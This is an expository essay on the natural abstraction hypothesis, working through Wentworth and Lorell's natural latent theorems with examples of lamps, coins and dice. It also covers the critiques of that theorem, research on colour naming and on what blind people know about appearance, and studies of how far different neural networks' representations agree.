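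The converse also holds. If Alice's latent mediates, and she can be sure that Bob's will determine it whatever mediating latent Bob uses, then hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This is an odd choice, but it mediates, because once he knows X₁, X₂ can't tell him any more about it. In the lamp example, Alice's own latent is the state of the first lamp. For her guarantee to hold when Bob uses X₁, X₁ alone must determine her latent. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Those two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

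Alice and Bob may well share a concept that isn't a natural latent, perhaps because they went to the same school. The "only if" half means only that Alice couldn't have inferred this from their agreement about X₁ and X₂, because the guarantee has to cover every possible Bob, including one who merely memorises what he sees.

The theorem also gives a partial answer to Quine. No observation reveals the drift of the universe, so the drift is not redundant, and a physicist who believes in it has no guarantee that anyone else's model contains it. But other parts of her theory may be natural latents, and those carry over to other models. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as Newton's gravity survives in general relativity as an approximation. Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists have repeatedly failed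 to think of the theories that later replaced their own. The check would be valuable because the guarantee covers theories nobody has thought of yet, so long as they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and explain how the two are related. Einstein's predictions differ slightly from Newton's, so the gravity example satisfies the assumptions only approximately.

### Two batches of coin flips

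Hardly anything in the world meets the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove the theorem with errors. The mediation error is the amount of information, in bits, that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once we know the mediator. The redundancy error is the conditional entropy of the redundant latent given one observation, or the larger of the two values if they differ. They show that

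H(redundant latent | mediator) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

They illustrate this with a coin. Carol doesn't know how strongly the coin favours heads, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians differ in only about 2% of cases, and these occur when the coin is close to fair.

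The bias mediates between the batches exactly, so the mediation error is zero. The median is approximately redundant because Carol can read the first batch's median directly from that batch, and can predict it from the second batch with an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. As a rough check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is hard to predict only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of about 6%, and the median is then about as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

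The theorem therefore implies that the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because only one of them is above zero. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

Translation works in only one direction here. If Bob thinks in terms of the coin's exact bias and Carol only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", he can nearly always work out her answer, but she can't work out his.

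Using the bias itself as the natural latent still leaves some error. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, which they divide into two batches of 500 because the error their theorem allows grows with the number of separate observations. They expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent, since either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it. How good the approximation is depends on how precisely we describe the bias. From 500 rolls we can learn the chance of a six only to within about two percentage points. If we record it to a tenth of a point, the two batches will usually give different values, so redundancy fails. If we round to the nearest ten points, the batches will mostly agree, but the rounded value won't account for all of the correlation between them. A batch with unusually many sixes for its ten-point range still makes it more likely that the other batch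 has many sixes too. An intermediate rounding works best, but no rounding removes both errors.

### Two lamps that usually match

The lamps make it possible to follow the errors from perfect translation down to none. X₁ and X₂ are the states of the lamps, each on or off with equal probability, and they match with probability p. Alice's latent is X₁ and Bob's is X₂. Both are mediators, for the reason given above. If Alice wants to recover her latent from Bob's, the best she can do is assume that her lamp is in the same state as his, and she will be wrong with probability 1 − p. The uncertainty that remains is

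H(X₁ | X₂) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Of the one bit of uncertainty she started with, 0.08 bits remain at p = 0.99. At p = 0.8, 0.72 bits remain, although she still guesses right four times in five.

No exact natural latent exists here unless the lamps always match, always differ, or are independent. An exact natural latent would be a function of each lamp alone, and the two functions would have to agree for every combination of lamp states that can occur. Both lamps are sometimes on, so the functions must give the same value for "first lamp on" and "second lamp on". The first is sometimes on while the second is off, so "second lamp off" must have that value too. The first is sometimes off while the second is on, so "first lamp off" must also have it. The latent is therefore constant. A constant carries no information about the lamps, so it can mediate between them only if they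 are already independent.

Wentworth and Lorell state that, in general, two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity is always the same whichever observation we calculate it from, and the observations are independent given that quantity. Most pairs of things in the world fail this test, and some lack even a good approximate natural latent. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth claims only that the conditions establish an approximate match between two minds' variables "in at least some cases".

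A constant may still be the best approximation. It is perfectly redundant, since we know its value without looking at either lamp, and its mediation error equals all the information the lamps carry about each other.

| Chance that the lamps match | Alice's latent, given Bob's (bits) | Link left unexplained by a constant (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
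| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When the lamps match on 99 evenings in 100, it makes sense to say that Alice and Bob have roughly the same concept, something like "an evening with the lamps on". At p = 0.8, a latent that ignores the lamps comes closer to meeting the two conditions than Alice's does. The change happens around p = 0.89, but both errors vary smoothly, so anyone who wants to say whether Alice and Bob share a concept has to decide how much error to accept.

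The table also shows why the remaining uncertainty should be compared with the initial uncertainty. A constant has no uncertainty, so anyone's model determines it perfectly. The 0.08 bits left at p = 0.99 matter only because Alice's latent started with one full bit of uncertainty.

### What the two minds must already share

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed Wentworth's research before the new theorems appeared. Some of its criticisms no longer apply, but others concern assumptions that the newer paper also makes.

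All of Wentworth's definitions start from a division of the world into separate variables, and the result can depend on which division is used. For example, two particles on a line might be either both near +1 or both near −1, each with a small random error of its own. If the variables X₁ and X₂ are their positions, the side they are on is close to a natural latent, because either position reveals it and it explains why the positions are related. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass reveals the side, but the distance gives no information about it, so these two variables are practically independent and have only a trivial natural latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that physicists often use both descriptions, and that neither is obviously the right one.

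Wentworth answers that physics supplies the division. Things mostly affect what is near them, so a mind will naturally treat each small region of space as a unit, and how it describes the inside of each region makes no difference to the result. This seems convincing for eyes and cameras, whose signals come from one place at a time, but less so for a mind that receives averages over many places, such as economic statistics. *Natural Latents* leaves the question open and explicitly assumes that Alice and Bob agree on some way to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂.

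Alice and Bob must also agree on the probabilities for X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. The theorem has error terms for mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that their predictions match exactly, which is seldom true of two real minds. Because the theory starts from this agreement, it can't explain how the two minds reached it.

### Translation that is possible but useless

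Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that two minds share a concept. Suppose Bob's latent is a complete record of every molecule in the first chunk of gas. The record determines the temperature, so Alice's latent is a function of his, as the theorem requires. But Bob may never have calculated an average, so he could have this information without having the concept of temperature. Similarly, in a large neural network, the information in a person's concept might be spread across thousands of variables, none of which corresponds to the concept.

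Chan, Lang and Jenner give a more extreme example. Cryptographers use functions that are believed to be easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, even though every output comes from exactly one input. If Alice stores a number and Bob stores the output of such a function for that number, each number determines the other, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. Calculating Bob's number from Alice's is easy, but recovering Alice's from Bob's might take more computing time than anyone will ever have. Conditional entropy doesn't reflect this difference because it measures what is possible in principle, regardless of how much computation it takes.

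People who hope for shared concepts usually want a translation that someone can carry out. *Natural Latents* states all its results in terms of entropy, so its theorem doesn't establish how much work a translation would take, which has to be measured. A brain or a trained network is unlikely to scramble its variables as thoroughly as a cipher would, since it has to use them. But Wentworth and Lorell say that people who want to communicate would still have to find out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

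### From infinite distance to finite error

The new results do better on a different criticism, that Wentworth's earlier theorems applied only at infinite distance or after infinitely many steps. One of these, the Telephone theorem, concerns information that passes along a chain, as in the children's game where each player whispers a message to the next. Each stage depends only on the one before it, so the amount of information about the start can never rise along the chain. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must level off. In the limit, each stage passes on all the information about the start that remains.

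Chan, Lang and Jenner reply that most useful concepts would not count as natural if a natural concept had to survive at infinite distance. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to a person a few feet away, but noise would have drowned out all trace of it in another galaxy.

The lamps show the same weakness in another early definition, which depends on redrawing. One starts with the actual values of all the variables and replaces one of them with a random value that fits the others, then repeats this with another variable, and so on without end. Any information about the original values that survives must have been present in more than one place, so it counts as redundant. With lamps that match 99% of the time, each redraw loses a little information. After a hundred redraws, taking the lamps in turn, the latest value agrees with the original one only about 57% of the time, and in the limit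 no information is left. By that definition, two lamps that almost always match have nothing in common. With the error terms of the 2025 paper, they share a variable to within 0.08 bits, which is much more sensible.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also complained that many of the claims had only proof sketches. They wrote full proofs of the Telephone theorem and one other result. Wentworth told them that his proof of a third claim was wrong and that the claim itself was probably false. The theorems in *Natural Latents* have complete proofs. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a looser kind of natural latent, which may include some randomness of its own. It only requires that either observation alone give nearly as much information about the latent as both together. This kind is easier to find but gives weaker guarantees. They thought they had proved that wherever a loose natural latent approximately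 exists, a strict one does too. An update to the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so the question is still open.

Several of the main claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis have not been proved. One is that the summaries are small. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of the same novel, the natural latent is the entire text, since either copy reveals it and it accounts for everything the copies have in common. It meets both conditions perfectly but is no shorter than either copy. Wentworth once wrote that the claim about small summaries was "basically proven", but Chan, Lang and Jenner dispute this. They agree that the actual world has good small summaries, but we know this from experience, not from the mathematics.

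Another claim is that the available concepts are distinct options with gaps between them. Any two natural latents for the same pair of observations must match, at least approximately, which rules out a range of very different ones. But a natural latent contains everything the two observations share. For two distant parts of a turning gear, it would combine the speed of rotation with the temperature. The theory doesn't explain why a mind should separate speed and temperature into two concepts instead of using one of the endless mixtures of the two.

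There is also no theorem that learning leads to natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect it to because a natural latent is the smallest variable that acts as a mediator, but they offer this as intuition. Chan, Lang and Jenner advised readers to judge the hypothesis mostly on evidence other than its theorems, and complained that by 2023 nobody had run a major experiment to test it. *Natural Latents* is also entirely theoretical.

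## How senses, goals and limited capacity make concepts differ

The theorem about natural latents requires two minds to make the same predictions about the same observations, and few pairs of minds do. If a colour camera and a black-and-white camera film the same street for a year, a program that learns only from the black-and-white footage will have no concept of blue.

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the natural abstraction hypothesis, Alfred Harwood argues that cognitive systems agree on a concept almost entirely because they are alike, and hardly at all because the world is easy to summarise. He uses the two cameras to show that the systems need similar senses. They also need similar surroundings, since a man who has spent his whole life on North Sentinel Island has no concept of a laptop. They need similar limits on memory and computation, since a tarantula would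 not form the concept *Bulgaria* however many lectures on Bulgarian history it attended. And they need similar goals. Honeybees recognise the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away, but people had no concept of that dance until researchers had spent years studying bees.

A defender of the hypothesis can find an excuse for each of these cases. Harwood objects that someone who accepts all the excuses is left claiming only that identical systems form identical concepts, which is true but not very interesting.

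### A game with 36 squares

Harwood describes a simple game to separate the effect of goals from everything else. The board has six rows of six squares, each black or white at random. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, the player gets one point for every black square in the top half and one for every white square in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36.

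One perfect program is a lookup table, which has separate instructions for every square. If the cursor is on the first square, the program flips the square if it is white and moves on if it is black. With two such instructions for each of the 36 squares, the program has 72 instructions and takes up a lot of memory, but none of them refers to a half of the board. If training penalises long programs, we would expect a shorter one that flips white squares in the top half, flips black squares in the bottom half, and otherwise moves on. This program needs the categories "top half" and "bottom half", which ignore a square's exact position and keep only what matters for the score. A player therefore needs concepts for this game only if it has too little memory for the lookup table.

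Suppose a second player has just as little memory but a different scoring rule. It gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the four-by-four centre. Its short program uses "rim" and "centre" but not the two halves. Both players see the same board in the same way, yet their concepts have nothing in common. The centre has eight squares in each half of the board and the rim has ten in each, so learning that a square is in the centre leaves the full one bit of uncertainty about which half it is in.

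This is a thought experiment, and Harwood says only that he suspects trained programs would turn out this way, which seems a safe guess. But the game is less of a problem for Wentworth than it looks. The board starts out random, so no square carries information about any other and there is nothing to summarise. All four categories come from the scoring rules. One of Harwood's commenters makes roughly this point, and adds that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's categories to predict which squares were about to change. The halves would then be a fact about the world, because the world would include a player whose goals depended on them. The game shows that goals can produce concepts where the surroundings offer none, but not what happens when the surroundings have a strong structure and the goals favour different concepts.

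### Wentworth's replies

In the comments on the essay, Wentworth agrees that two systems need mostly the same surroundings for their concepts to converge, and that if their surroundings differ, a difference in their concepts is weak evidence about the hypothesis. He doesn't agree that they need similar senses. He says that the more their senses differ, the more capable they have to be before their concepts converge. Nobody can see infrared light or radio waves, but people acquired both concepts as their abilities grew. William Herschel discovered infrared in 1800, when a thermometer he had placed just beyond the red end of a spectrum warmed up.

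Wentworth also denies that systems need similar goals or limits to converge on the same concepts, so long as their goals reward fairly general abilities and they actually acquire those abilities. A program that only plays one game on a 36-square board doesn't meet this condition. Harwood asked whether the claim would hold even for an agent with a very strange goal, such as putting particular atoms in particular positions, and Wentworth said yes. The agent could in principle do without natural abstractions, but it might then have to simulate everything at the quantum level or learn from exponentially more data. Since hardly any system can do either, he expects nearly all highly capable systems to use the natural abstractions, whatever their goals.

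Weaker or more specialised agents will use only some of the available concepts, and agents with similar senses or goals will use more similar subsets. According to Wentworth, this claim still has content because the full set of concepts is discrete, with gaps between the options.

Wentworth says that one standard way to falsify his hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals, pressures or constraints don't converge on the same concepts. For example, two generally capable systems in the same surroundings might settle on different concepts because their goals differ. A continuous range of concepts would also count against the hypothesis. An experimenter could look for one by changing a learner's goal a little at a time. If the learner's concepts also changed gradually, instead of staying the same with occasional jumps, that would be evidence against the claim that concepts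 are discrete.

Wentworth says that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. But if we call a system incapable because it lacks one of them, no observation could count against the hypothesis. Experimenters would have to measure capability separately, for instance by success on a wide range of tasks chosen before looking at any system's concepts. Harwood had a similar problem in conversations. When he pointed out systems that don't share abstractions, people would say that they obviously agreed and move on to another part of the hypothesis.

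### Naturalness as a matter of cost

Another commenter suggested that naturalness might be a matter of degree. On this view, some abstractions are easier to use than others, and agents tend to end up with the easy ones. An abstraction that is easy for one agent to use is usually easy for another, although in theory this can differ between agents. The strong version of Wentworth's hypothesis would then be that a few abstractions are very easy to use and the next easiest is much harder.

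In the pixel game, the number of bits needed to specify a pattern rises gradually, with no such gap. Only ten target patterns divide the board with a single horizontal line, because there are five lines and either side can be black, so specifying one takes about 3.3 bits. Fewer than 900 patterns consist of a rectangle on a plain background, so specifying one takes just under 10 bits. An arbitrary pattern takes 36 bits, and patterns with two rectangles, or with one rectangle and a stray square, fall between these last two. The number of bits also depends on the player. A player who located each square by its number of steps from the edge would need fewer bits to define "rim" than "top half".

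Wentworth says that only the natural abstractions are both correct and easy to compute with, so he doesn't think ease of computation alone sets them apart. Reasoning in full detail is correct but takes a lot of computation, while using a summary that doesn't match the world takes little computation but gives wrong predictions. His argument is convincing for the gas in a box, but not for the pixel board, where "top half" and "top third" are equally easy to compute and equally accurate, and only the scoring rule favours one of them.

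Harwood reports that another researcher, Alex Altair, suggested a compromise to him. Small changes in an agent's goals may produce only small changes in its concepts, and a large change in concepts may require enormously different goals. The pixel game doesn't contradict this. Its two scoring rules call for different colours on 18 of the 36 squares, as we would expect from two unrelated rules. If we changed the first rule for only one square, the player could keep the concept "top half" and remember one exception. For more complicated agents, someone would still have to define the size of a change in goals, and Harwood knew of no work that had done so.

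### Sharks and dolphins

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's, using an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy and the physics of water allows few good ways to do it. Convergence also depends on what the animals started with. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks, whose shape depends on having a backbone. The essay argues that learners likewise form similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, try to do similar things, and have only a few good solutions to choose from. If one of these conditions changes, their concepts may no longer agree.

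Minds share some surroundings more widely than others. Every mind in the universe encounters objects that persist and events that cause other events, so the essay predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic and geometry. Aliens who also lived at our scale, in a world of metres, seconds and kilograms, would probably tell solids from liquids and have concepts such as *container* and *path*. We should expect *chair*, *money* and *promise* only from aliens who had studied the Earth or learned from human data. Every system also faces pressure to economise, because computation always uses resources. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to fix its exact state, but its position, its momentum and a few other variables are often enough. This saves so much computation that few capable learners are likely to lack the concept of a solid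 object.

Wentworth could agree with nearly all of this. The dispute is over what agreement between learners shows. If two similar learners both form the concept *apple*, the cause could be the world or something the learners share. Both hypotheses predict the agreement, so it is no reason to prefer Wentworth's. The agreement may also be shallow. Some image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs but disagree when someone alters the picture very slightly. The essay concludes that natural latents are one important source of convergence but don't determine which concepts a particular learner will use.

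Several commenters saw little difference between the two hypotheses. One argued that the important pressures are close to universal, since every learner needs to predict well and to use little time and memory. If these two pressures are enough for convergence, nearly all minds will converge, and the modest hypothesis becomes the ambitious one. If learners need to share more than that, the claim is no longer strong enough to be interesting. Another commenter said that the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are parts of the same phenomenon, since wings wouldn't have evolved repeatedly without those laws.

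That is true of wings, but the squid shows that the same physics can allow more than one good design. Universal pressures also support convergence less than they seem to. No mind can predict everything, so it has to use its limited memory for some predictions and give up others, and the choice depends on its goals. In the pixel game, both players were under the same pressure to be brief but ended up with different categories.

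The essay's practical concern is the concept *good*. Some people think that training on human data has given certain AI models a general concept of goodness. If the concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, a model's version should still match ours when a powerful system acts on it. If it is only convergent, the model's version could match ours in all the usual cases but differ under strong optimisation. The commenter who stressed universal pressures guessed that *good* is not a natural abstraction. Someone else pointed out that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as a cooperative primate, and that an intelligent species of social insect might not share our idea of good. A third person replied that instincts differ from concepts, since people have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism without being either completely selfish or completely altruistic.

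### Colour names and the price of precision

Hue varies continuously, which makes colour a hard case for the view that concepts come as separate options. Languages divide colours differently, and some have one word for both green and blue. But unrelated languages share many colour categories. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain both facts by supposing that every language compresses colours into words and has to balance precision against simplicity.

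Their data come mostly from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips. In their model, a speaker looks at a chip and forms a meaning, M, which is a blurred patch of similar colours because her perception is imprecise. She says a word, W, and the listener uses it to estimate the colour, U. An efficient language is one that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

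F = I(M; W) − β · I(W; U).

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another. The first term is the complexity of the language, which is zero if speakers use one word for everything and highest if every chip has its own word. The second term is accuracy, or how much information the word gives the listener about the colour. β sets how many bits of added complexity one more bit of accuracy justifies. The formula is called the information bottleneck because everything the listener learns has to pass through the word.

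An invented example with four equally common colours (red, orange, blue and turquoise) shows how the terms trade off. When a speaker sees red, she assigns a probability of 80% to red and 20% to orange, and these are reversed when she sees orange. She confuses blue and turquoise to the same extent.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
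| Red with orange, blue with turquoise | 1 | 1 |
| Red with blue, orange with turquoise | 1 | 0.28 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.28 |

The system that groups red with blue uses as many bits as the one that groups red with orange but gives the listener far less information, so it is never efficient. Which of the other systems is best depends on β. If β is below 1, one word is best. Going from two words to four takes a second bit and adds only 0.28 bits of accuracy, which is worthwhile only if β is above 3.6. Two languages with different values of β can therefore have different categories and both be efficient.

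This assumes that each colour has one fixed name. If speakers can vary the names they use, then in the best system at a β of 3.2 they have four words but use them loosely, calling red "orange" about one time in six. Vague boundaries and inconsistent naming can be efficient, and both were common in the survey.

Real languages were close to the theoretical limit, missing it by 0.18 bits on average. Their values of β were around 1.03, which means accuracy carried only slightly more weight than economy. To test whether almost any sensible set of colour words would do as well, Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted each language's system around the circle of hues, producing 39 variants with the same arrangement of categories in the wrong places. Of the languages they studied, 93% did better than all of their variants, and the rest did better than most of theirs. This is a more demanding comparison than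 random shuffling, because the variants are still orderly.

The results do not clearly favour either side on discreteness. As β increases, the best possible system gains new categories at particular values of β, which resembles the gaps Wentworth expects. Near those values, though, the new category is weak, and the model predicts that speakers will disagree about what to call its colours. Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main colour categories and almost the same β, but speakers agree on blue much less in Agarabi than in Dyimini, where it is well established. It would be hard to say exactly when a language acquires the category *blue*. The results also cover only categories that people have words for, and someone whose language has one word for green and blue may still see the difference.

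The model wrongly predicts that the simplest systems will have a yellow category, followed by black, white and red, whereas the simplest real ones have black, white and red and no prominent yellow. It also needs an estimate of how often people have to mention each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived one from the naming data and averaged it over languages, which is slightly circular, although they tested it on languages they had left out. When they assumed instead that all colours come up equally often, the average miss rose from 0.18 to 0.24 bits, and the real categories resembled the ideal ones much less. Colour categories evidently depend on what people need to talk about as well as what they see, as *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) also argues. Because the model assumes the same needs for every language, we can't use it to measure how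 much the goals of a particular people affect their colour words.

Whether colours lie close together depends on the coordinates used to describe them. According to a comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, colours that form a tight cluster in a screen's red, green and blue values often don't form one in another common system. Zaslavsky and colleagues' analysis of colour naming assumes that everyone has the same kind of vision, because it uses coordinates in which distance roughly matches how different two nearby colours look to a person. The agreement between languages therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of mind.

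Later work has applied the model to artificial learners. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on a game that required telling colours apart. The networks developed naming systems that balanced accuracy and complexity in a very similar way to human languages. This balance depended on the networks having to communicate in discrete symbols, and Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour categories don't require any biological constraint specific to humans. A more recent study, *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, adds success at the task as a third quantity to trade off against accuracy and complexity. Its networks received the colours in the same human-based coordinates that Zaslavsky and colleagues used, so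 in effect they started with human colour vision.

Researchers also disagree about how languages become efficient. Learners may simplify the words they inherit, or speakers and listeners may adjust them in conversation. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) taught people invented colour terms from a few examples and used their answers to teach the next participants. The invented systems came to resemble those of real languages, although nobody was trying to communicate. But Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* that some researchers think learning only makes a language simpler, in which case the pressure to be informative has to come from use. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) gives a role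 to both learning and communication. If that is right, colour categories depend on both the limits of human memory and what people want to tell each other.

Differences in eyesight might also explain some of the variation. Years of strong sunlight turn the eye's lens brown, so less blue light gets through, and this could be why some languages don't separate green from blue. Critics answered that the brain corrects for a constant tint, and that different communicative needs are a simpler explanation. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2023), who had proposed the role for sunlight, replied by drawing on more recent studies.

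### What people born blind know about appearance

Blindness is a much larger change to one sense, but it leaves the rest of a person's surroundings largely the same. According to an intuition going back to the philosopher John Locke, a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would never really understand colour.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35, on the size, height, shape, texture and colour of animals. Blind and sighted participants agreed to a considerable extent, but not completely. According to a review of the results in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, everyone judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

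Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. A mammal that lives on land probably has legs, but it is harder to infer that it is grey. If blind people instead learned what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them, we would expect more agreement about colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

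Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups thought that two bananas would probably be the same colour, as would two stop signs, while two cars might well differ. They also gave similar answers about objects the experimenters had invented, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, for which no one could have memorised the answer. So the blind participants understood how colour depends on what a thing is and what it is for, even when they were less sure which colour it was.

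People can also know what colour something is without using colour to sort it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Blind and sighted people would have agreed closely on a test of colour knowledge, but less on a test of which items are similar.

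*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people judged similarity differently, agreeing least about which birds are alike and more about places, such as a swamp and a bay. Even so, the brains of blind participants had areas specialised for living things. Sight may not fully explain the disagreement about birds. Sighted people in industrial societies tend to compare animals by how they look, while experts, and people who live closer to nature, pay more attention to behaviour and habitat. The study does not show whether a blind and a sighted ornithologist would agree more than two people who know little about birds.

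The loss of sight seems to matter less where another sense can take over. For example, people can feel the shape and size of a cup but not its colour. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people conveyed words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured about as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, such as a banana, and relatively less often for animals and for objects too large to handle. When participants listed features instead, blind people gave fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did.

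All this supports Wentworth's view that minds with different senses can share many concepts. A commenter on Harwood's essay makes the same argument using the example of people who are deaf and blind. Some of them follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma, and they can learn to use the concepts everyone else uses.

But the people in these studies lived among others who had the sense they lacked. Barratt, who summarised the 2021 experiments for the British Psychological Society, thinks the blind participants' knowledge of colour almost certainly came from language. They could learn from other people that colour exists, whereas Herschel had to discover infrared himself. A population that had never had sight might still discover with instruments that light has different wavelengths, but it would have no obvious reason to divide them where English divides green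 from blue.

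## How far artificial neural networks agree with one another

People born blind can learn about colour from what sighted people tell them. A language model is a more extreme case because it receives only text. If its concepts matched those of a network trained only on photographs, similar senses could not explain the match, and the structure of the world would be an obvious candidate.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. On this view, a photograph of a cow and a sentence about a cow both reflect the same world, so networks trained on images and networks trained on text will end up with similar representations of it. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of an ideal reality.

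Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. They then found each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. They compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The overlap rose as the language models got better at predicting text. They inferred that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

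The overlap itself was low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135. This means that the two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The case for the hypothesis depends mostly on the overlap rising with capability, and on the assumption that it will keep rising.

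### What remains after correcting for chance

Wider and deeper networks score as more alike by chance, and more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so size alone could explain some of the rise in similarity with capability. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model and corrected each score for chance by shuffling. The correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how much two arrangements still differ after one is rotated and rescaled to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

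Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 is weak support for a claim about how all networks will develop. Huh and colleagues had already found only a weak trend with centred kernel alignment.

Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which items are near which. This is a weaker claim than full convergence, since two arrangements that matched completely would also have the same neighbours. It held for videos too, but the overlap in neighbours rose with the size of the language model only when the video model was also large. A weak network can therefore limit the agreement however good the other network is.

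### The same neighbours at different distances

Unlike centred kernel alignment, neighbour overlap ignores distances and covers only small neighbourhoods. To find out which difference mattered, You and colleagues used their count of shared shortest links, which ignores distances but covers the whole arrangement.

They also tested 204 pairs of models on the 1,024 pictures and captions. Every pair did better than chance on both measures, and agreement on both generally rose with model size. Pairs that scored well on one measure nearly always scored well on the other (rank correlation 0.968). So the agreement about which items are related extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

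You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link counted with a weight of

w = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its distances in the two networks, adjusted for the overall scale of each. The weight is 1 if the distances are equal. The number τ sets the tolerance, and a smaller τ is stricter.

| Tolerance τ | Weight when one distance is 10% larger | Local score, as a share of its baseline | Global score, as a share of its baseline |
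|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The baseline is the score when distances don't count. All three local figures, even the drop to 5.8%, are consistent with one moderate level of disagreement. Suppose the difference between the logarithms of the two distances averages 0.16, which makes one distance about 17% larger than the other. If the differences follow an exponential distribution, in which small differences are more common than large ones, the formula gives 86%, 38% and 6%. This is only a rough fit, because the published scores also involve a search over layers and a correction for chance.

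These results are direct evidence that agreement comes in degrees. For the same networks and pictures, the score falls gradually from its full value almost to zero as we require a more exact match. Even at a τ of 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still had local scores above chance, and 40.2% had global scores above chance.

Some of the fall comes from the formula itself, since any weight below 1 lowers the score. The more informative result is that the score rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance tightened. More capable models agree more about what is related to what, but their agreement about distances improves much less. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that we should describe what two models share by listing all the tests of agreement they pass, and that the training procedure and objective determine which tests they pass reliably.

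### A thousand pictures or fifteen million

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, so two networks can agree on it without having much in common. Koepke and colleagues therefore added more pictures and captions to give each item closer neighbours. With 15 million items, the overlap between the networks' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the larger set, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, and both choices are reasonable.

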